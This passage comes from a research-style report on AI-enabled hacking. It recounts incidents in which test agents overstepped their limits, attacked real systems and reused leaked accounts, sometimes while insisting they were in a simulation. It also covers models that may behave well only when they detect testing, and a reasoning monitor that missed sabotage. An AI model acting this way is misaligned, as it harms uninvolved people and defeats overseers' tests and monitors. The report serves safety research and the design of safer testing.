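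The differences between models also suggest a disposition to overstep. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. Sol did so in one of 35. If the two were equally prone to it, a gap that large in Sol's favour would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't entirely, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

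In Anthropic's incidents, the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given, and one stopped after identifying its target as real. But when researchers reran that case, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other developers' models, so the problems are probably not all due to a peculiarity of Mythos 5.

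OpenAI and Anthropic found different evidence in their training records about where such a tendency comes from. OpenAI saw agents probe forbidden infrastructure more often as one of the research model's training runs went on. Anthropic found no increase in biased reasoning during training and could not identify a single root cause. Both findings could be right, because the companies measured different behaviours.

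A combination of these causes best fits the evidence. Training appears to have given some models a habit of pursuing a task by any available means. Very hard tasks triggered that habit, the instructions did little to restrain it, and poor isolation allowed the resulting actions to affect real people. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of the attacks, but a developer that relied on them alone would depend on the model to interpret its limits fairly just when a looser reading would most help it finish the task.

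### What the testers changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, locked away the research model and stopped all work with it by 25 July. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. High-risk agents now run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, so one failure should not let them out.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing. Serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had also received warnings in June and July, and the tests continued. The pause rule may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring.

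Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It found that the monitor would have missed Mythos 5's attack on the Python repository, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, after work supported by the NCSC. Staff must now justify internet access for each test rather than grant it by default, and finer network controls limit what agents can reach. Tests are now monitored in real time, and actions outside the task can be blocked. AISI also checks that each task can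 be solved by the intended route, and designs tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its limits.

These restrictions make tests less realistic. The models on Zero Energy, for example, had no internet access. A tester could restore some realism by adding approved tools and copies of useful websites to the sandbox, but someone would have to choose them.

The Australian government's November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly tells testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as warning that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". In Hugging Face's case, for example, OpenAI's alert came six days after the damage was done.

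### OpenAI's follow-up test

OpenAI also tested whether its next model would behave better. It placed the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with *honeypots*, tempting targets outside the task, and instructed the models to develop exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued the out-of-scope targets in 56% of trials. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

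The comparison is good evidence that the two models behave differently in this situation. Sol's result is also informative by itself, because it reproduces in a controlled setting something that Sol had helped to do in July. Astra's zero is harder to interpret. If a model attacks with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no attacks in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that attacked real systems in 3% of tasks would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 trials without an attack. A model that attacked in one of every 1,000 tasks would have a 90% chance, and would still attack about 100 times in 100,000 tasks.

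More trials would reduce that uncertainty, but they would not show how Astra behaves when the temptation is different. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident and was strengthening its alignment training over the same weeks, so Astra may have learned to avoid this particular kind of temptation. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target by corrupting software it relies on. The two results are compatible, because a model can leave the infrastructure around its test alone and still be willing to tamper with other people's software.

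A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after release to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The revision also says readers should weigh the results alongside signs that the model detects when it is being evaluated. Another reason for caution is that on 19 July, agents running a different model from the same family gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says that model had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If so, Astra's restraint depends on its post-training having worked.

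Anthropic recreated its Mythos 5 incident in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure could overstate how often they would harm real people. But it could also be accurate, since Mythos 5 had said it was in a simulation while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model says it is in a simulation.

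XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested. The effects of better training should carry over to real work, but a model that behaves better only because it recognises tests could go back to its old behaviour outside them. The simulations run so far can't separate the two explanations. Connecting agents to real systems would make the simulations more realistic, but it would also bring back the danger that the new rules are meant to remove.

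## What has gone unstudied, and which research would fill the gaps

Safety researchers have done a lot of work on AI-enabled hacking since 2020, but they have put far more of it into measuring what models can do than into finding out what follows from those capabilities. AISI, for example, was running a routine comparison of two cyber ranges when its agents attacked real people. The claim that safety researchers neglect hacking was fairer a few years ago. According to *how do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a LessWrong post by someone who runs an AI security course, the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety, did not treat AI security as a safety cause in 2020, and it wasn't really a cybersecurity problem then either.

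### Where the effort has gone

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences on AI and AI ethics. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers a year to 1,300. These totals cover all of AI safety and exclude security conferences, so they are a poor guide to how much attention cyber gets. The figures on method are more useful. Silva, who mainly criticizes the field for overlooking racism, found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly.

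UK AISI's publications also lean towards measuring models. Of the ten posts with "cyber" in the title that it published between February and October 2026, eight were about measurement, one described the July incident and one was about defence.

Research funding for cyber is modest. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, has a little over $10 million in total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, and three are clearly about cyber. The fund's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* asked mainly for proposals on deploying AI safely in security jobs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the most recent call closed in January 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also covers AI-aided vulnerability discovery,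 but the institute is changing the programme's focus and expects to fund only a few exceptional projects in its next round.

AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for protecting systems such as hospitals and financial markets. AISI's alignment programme is larger, with £27 million in funding and 60 projects in its first group, and some of that work may reduce unsanctioned attacks.

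Research agendas give cyber a high priority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends harder tests, faster patching and shared reports of serious AI-enabled incidents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had 14 people from industry, government and civil society score possible projects. Most of the ten projects rated most important would protect AI systems themselves, for example from theft. A project to link particular AI abilities to their effects on cybersecurity and society was not among those ten, though it ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness.

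The claim that safety research neglects cyber is wrong overall but largely right about consequences and defence. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that AI security research has had a similar imbalance before. By early 2025, a 2013 paper on how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier had more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them from work on such images. Yet they found a striking absence of documented cases of attackers using the technique to do harm, which suggests that researchers may study a problem for years because it is easy to measure.

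### Is this ordinary security work?

Meserole told Congress in June that new AI capabilities do "not demand novel security practices". Access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring matter as much for AI as for anything else. One could conclude that safety researchers should leave the subject to the security profession, which has far more people and experience.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. Attackers in the autumn used familiar weaknesses, and ordinary network isolation would have prevented most of the harm in July.

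Gekker and colleagues reply that AI security is more than an extension of cybersecurity, because an agent can have the authority to act as well as flaws that others can exploit. They would still build on existing methods and develop new ones only where AI creates a new risk. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security services, including Irregular, and could profit if others took their advice. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

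The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Meserole also calls agent security an open research problem. A company's security team can patch a server, but it can't find out how often an unreleased model oversteps its limits or decide whether a developer should publish a model's weights. Answering those questions requires people who study models and have access to them.

### Networks that fight back

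Nobody knows how well the strongest models would do against a competent security team, because most tests have no defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) is one of the most direct attempts to find out. It ran an AI attacker against simulated networks, then repeated the attacks with an AI defender that could harden machines, watch for intruders and respond.

On two networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the best defensive strategy cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a simulated company, which was harder to protect, the attacker worked three times more slowly and took 45% fewer machines. A smaller defender model detected the intruder ten times faster than the larger one but failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself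 out. Against this smaller model, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results are encouraging for defence, but they don't separate the effect of repairing flaws from the effect of catching attackers, and some attacks may have failed only because of the repairs. One strategy gave the defender full control of every machine, which a real company might hesitate to do because a hasty change can stop people working. The companies behind the study sell AI security tools and cyber ranges, and some of the scenarios are private. The study also came out months before Astra.

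Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see it as an advantage that attackers and defenders will improve together, because the test will stay hard. But the score could then stay steady even if attackers became much more dangerous. Testers would need to keep one defender unchanged to detect this.

Other tests have come closer to real conditions. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested agents and professionals on a live university network with about 8,000 machines, where the best agent system outperformed nine of the ten professionals. In July, UK AISI had models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the original, and every model found a weakness worth patching. The defences that AISI and Irregular plan to add to their tests should also make those tests more realistic.

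Cost is the main obstacle to testing models against live defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that adding defenders makes a test much more complex and expensive, and that the result depends on how good the defenders are. Such tests would still be worth paying for. If Astra regularly lost to an ordinary security team, OpenAI would have a stronger case for releasing it widely, and a hospital would know that paying someone to watch its network was worthwhile. If Astra usually won, developers would have reason to restrict such models more tightly, and hospitals would need to rely more on fixing flaws before an attack.

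### Who gains from a model

RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots could not establish how much they helped novices, partly because it was too small. For a trial that compares completion rates, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share who finish without AI and $p_1$ the share who finish with it. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 40% of novices finish without AI and 58% with it, a gap of 18 points like the one RAND saw on its easiest challenge. The trial would need about 117 novices in each group, or 234 in total, whereas RAND had 157 participants.

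Agents may have made the question easier to answer. If they raised completion of a hard challenge from 5% to 50%, about a dozen people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could run a trial of that size in weeks, before the next model made the results obsolete.

Aguirre and colleagues want researchers to agree on standard uplift benchmarks and concentrate on bottleneck tasks, and regulators to make developers report uplift. In two AI Safety Fund projects, Nemesys Insights is working on a benchmark and uplift study for industrial control systems, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

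Experts are the least studied group. RAND's trial studied less skilled attackers, and few developers' thresholds cover help for experts. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* reports that teams with AI in the Hack The Box competition produced only 1.4 times as much overall, though AI seemed to help elite teams most. If a randomised trial found the same pattern, thresholds built around novices would not cover the people AI helps most. Such a trial would be hard to arrange because experts are scarce and expensive, and researchers would need a developer to switch off the safeguards.

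### How often attackers use AI

Neither governments nor companies can say how many attacks involve AI, and Bengio and colleagues note that incident reports rarely settle the question. News coverage doesn't settle it either. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents reported in the news, puts 18% of them in a category that combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm, and that share also depends on what journalists choose to write about.

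Aguirre and colleagues make the most useful proposal, which is for AI developers and threat analysts to build a widely accessible database that links misuse of models to malicious activity. Matching records of misuse with records of intrusions could show how many intrusions began with a hosted model. If many AI-assisted intrusions had no match, the attackers might be running open-weight models privately.

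Stricter account checks would be worth the inconvenience if most attackers turned out to use hosted models, perhaps through illegal resellers. If most used open-weight models, the checks would achieve little and the money would be better spent on patching.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange threat information privately. Meserole says companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and on whether the public could later see what they tell a government in confidence. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted rated better sharing their second most important priority, so the obstacle is mostly legal and commercial rather than a lack of interest.

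### Telling attackers from defenders

Developers block many legitimate requests because they can't tell who is asking. To judge whether a safeguard does more good than harm, researchers would need to know how many attackers it stops and how many defenders it blocks, ideally from the same group of users.

Current proposals mostly deal with the attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating the severity of jailbreaks, using the same four criteria as the scale Anthropic and its partners drafted in the summer. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026. If assessors broadly agree, a government facing another dispute like June's could base its decision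 on a rating instead of having to choose between competing opinions again.

Riegler and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak as a success only if the answer would actually help someone do harm. This definition could soon have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand adversarial manipulation but does not specify how robust they must be. That requirement doesn't take effect until December 2027, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and, if necessary, restrict them.

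The number of defenders that safeguards turn away is harder to study. Developers keep users' conversations private for good reasons, and even they seldom learn whether a blocked user was an attacker. Vetted access partly solves this problem because approved users have proved who they are. A developer could run its standard safeguards on these users' past requests and count how many they would have blocked, similar to how OpenAI compared completion rates for requests under standard and relaxed settings. That count would help the developer decide how wide a safety margin to keep, but approved professionals may not ask the same things as a small firm that never applied.

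### Limits that survive open release

Moonshot tried to filter attack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but started too late for the result to show whether filtering can work. In October, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and removed only what it was meant to, but did not necessarily withstand later fine-tuning. Filtering out hacking skills is unlikely to be any more durable.

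*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for *malicious fine-tuning* tests, in which researchers deliberately retrain an open model for harm and measure what it can then do. This is the right test for a developer about to publish weights. The developer could publish with some confidence if a serious effort to retrain the model failed to restore its hacking skills, but if a few days of retraining restored them, filtering would stop only people who didn't try to retrain the model.

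A convincing study would also need two large models that differ only in whether their original training data included attack material. Few organisations can afford to train even one, and those that can are under commercial pressure to make it as good at coding as possible. The retrained model would be dangerous, and a full account of how researchers made it would help others make one.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that limits on access to models are unlikely to last, because the technology spreads in too many ways, and that long-term security will likely depend more on resilience. That is probably right, but even a limit that lasted six months would give maintainers time they badly need.

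### Getting repairs made and installed

Maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws that AI has found in open-source software. The National Academies consider defensive work harder to speed up than attacks.

Research on AI-written repairs has begun. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had one AI system attack a target while another repaired it, over repeated rounds. They report that this made repairs more successful. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends funding AI research that helps defenders more than attackers.

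After a patch withstands an AI attacker, the harder steps remain. A maintainer has to trust it, and a hospital, for example, has to find a time to restart its machines. There is very little evidence on how much AI can shorten either delay. Anthropic and OpenAI could safely keep sending maintainers more reports if AI-written patches saved them most of their time, but would do better to pay for more maintainers and send fewer reports if most of the patches had to be rewritten. A study of these delays would be hard to speed up, because it would depend on volunteers who are already overloaded and on organisations that don't like to admit how long they leave flaws open.

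### Running dangerous tests safely

Filling any gap that involves testing a strong model also requires a safe place to test it. Joshua Saxe, who started Meta's team for testing advanced cyber capabilities, said in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* that the culture among training and testing teams at the labs has "a Wild West feeling".

There were warnings before July. In the study that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published in April, agents went beyond their assigned scope and looked up published solutions. The same month, UK AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of the operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much may also realise that it is being tested.

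AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March to measure whether agents can break out of containers. If the strongest models escaped from a widely used kind of container, testers would have to stop relying on it, even if that made tests slower. Gekker and colleagues also propose systematically working out how an AI system might attack the computers that run it. Their experts rated this the fifth most cost-effective project.

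AISI and OpenAI have both tightened their rules since the summer, but an outsider can't tell which of the new measures matter most. Comparing the measures would require companies to share near misses as well as public failures, but a later model could learn how to escape by reading a detailed account of an earlier escape.

### Does publishing attack research help attackers?

Much of this research would produce benchmarks, attack tools or lists of weaknesses, and researchers disagree about how much of it to publish.

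Liu and colleagues at Fudan argue that open cyber ranges are becoming necessary because they let anyone observe new attack skills under realistic conditions and repeat the test. Without them, outsiders have to trust AISI and the companies. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders need attacking agents of their own, because AI-driven attacks are inevitable and safeguards on models can't stop people who control open-weight ones. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are already useful enough for attacks to make the debate over restricting Mythos pointless.

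*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the spread of hacking tools in the past increased the number of potential attackers, because people with little skill could use programs that others had written. Such people often belong to no profession and don't feel bound by professional rules. The autumn's attacks are recent evidence for this, because the NCSC found attackers using frameworks that security professionals had built for authorised tests.

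Publication can also spoil a benchmark even if no attacker ever looks at it, because of the contamination that Irregular describes.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Defenders can use a score to decide what to prepare for, while attackers learn little from it beyond which model is good. But attackers can use a working attack framework the day it is published. AISI publishes scores and keeps its ranges private, which seems a sensible compromise. The Fudan team's open ranges are riskier, though they mostly contain known flaws. The evidence is weakest on how many additional attacks a published tool causes, since some attackers would otherwise have built or bought another one.

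Withholding a tool's code while publishing a paper about it may also stop being an effective safeguard. In October, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If agents can rebuild attack frameworks this way, researchers will have to be careful about what they describe as well as what code they release.

### Which gaps matter most now

The order below is a judgement about which answers could change decisions that developers, governments and defenders are making this winter.

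| Rank | Gap | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance against active defenders | Developers are releasing models that beat undefended networks, and organisations are deciding whether to spend on monitoring or on removing flaws |
| 2 | Patching capacity | Open-weight models as strong as Astra could arrive early in 2027, so money spent on the wrong step now would waste most of the remaining time |
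| 3 | Safe ways to run dangerous tests | Laboratories run these tests every week and a failure can harm strangers, but strict isolation already offers a workable precaution |
| 4 | Safeguards that can tell attackers from defenders | Blocks hinder defenders every day, though vetted access helps some of them |
| 5 | True frequency of AI-assisted attacks | The answer would show whether to concentrate on hosted or open-weight models, but the basic advice to defenders would stay the same |
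| 6 | Limits that survive open release | A method that worked would matter enormously, but no developer has one ready to use |
| 7 | Uplift for people of different skill | Thresholds depend on it, but agents now do so much of the work that the user's own skill matters less with each new model |
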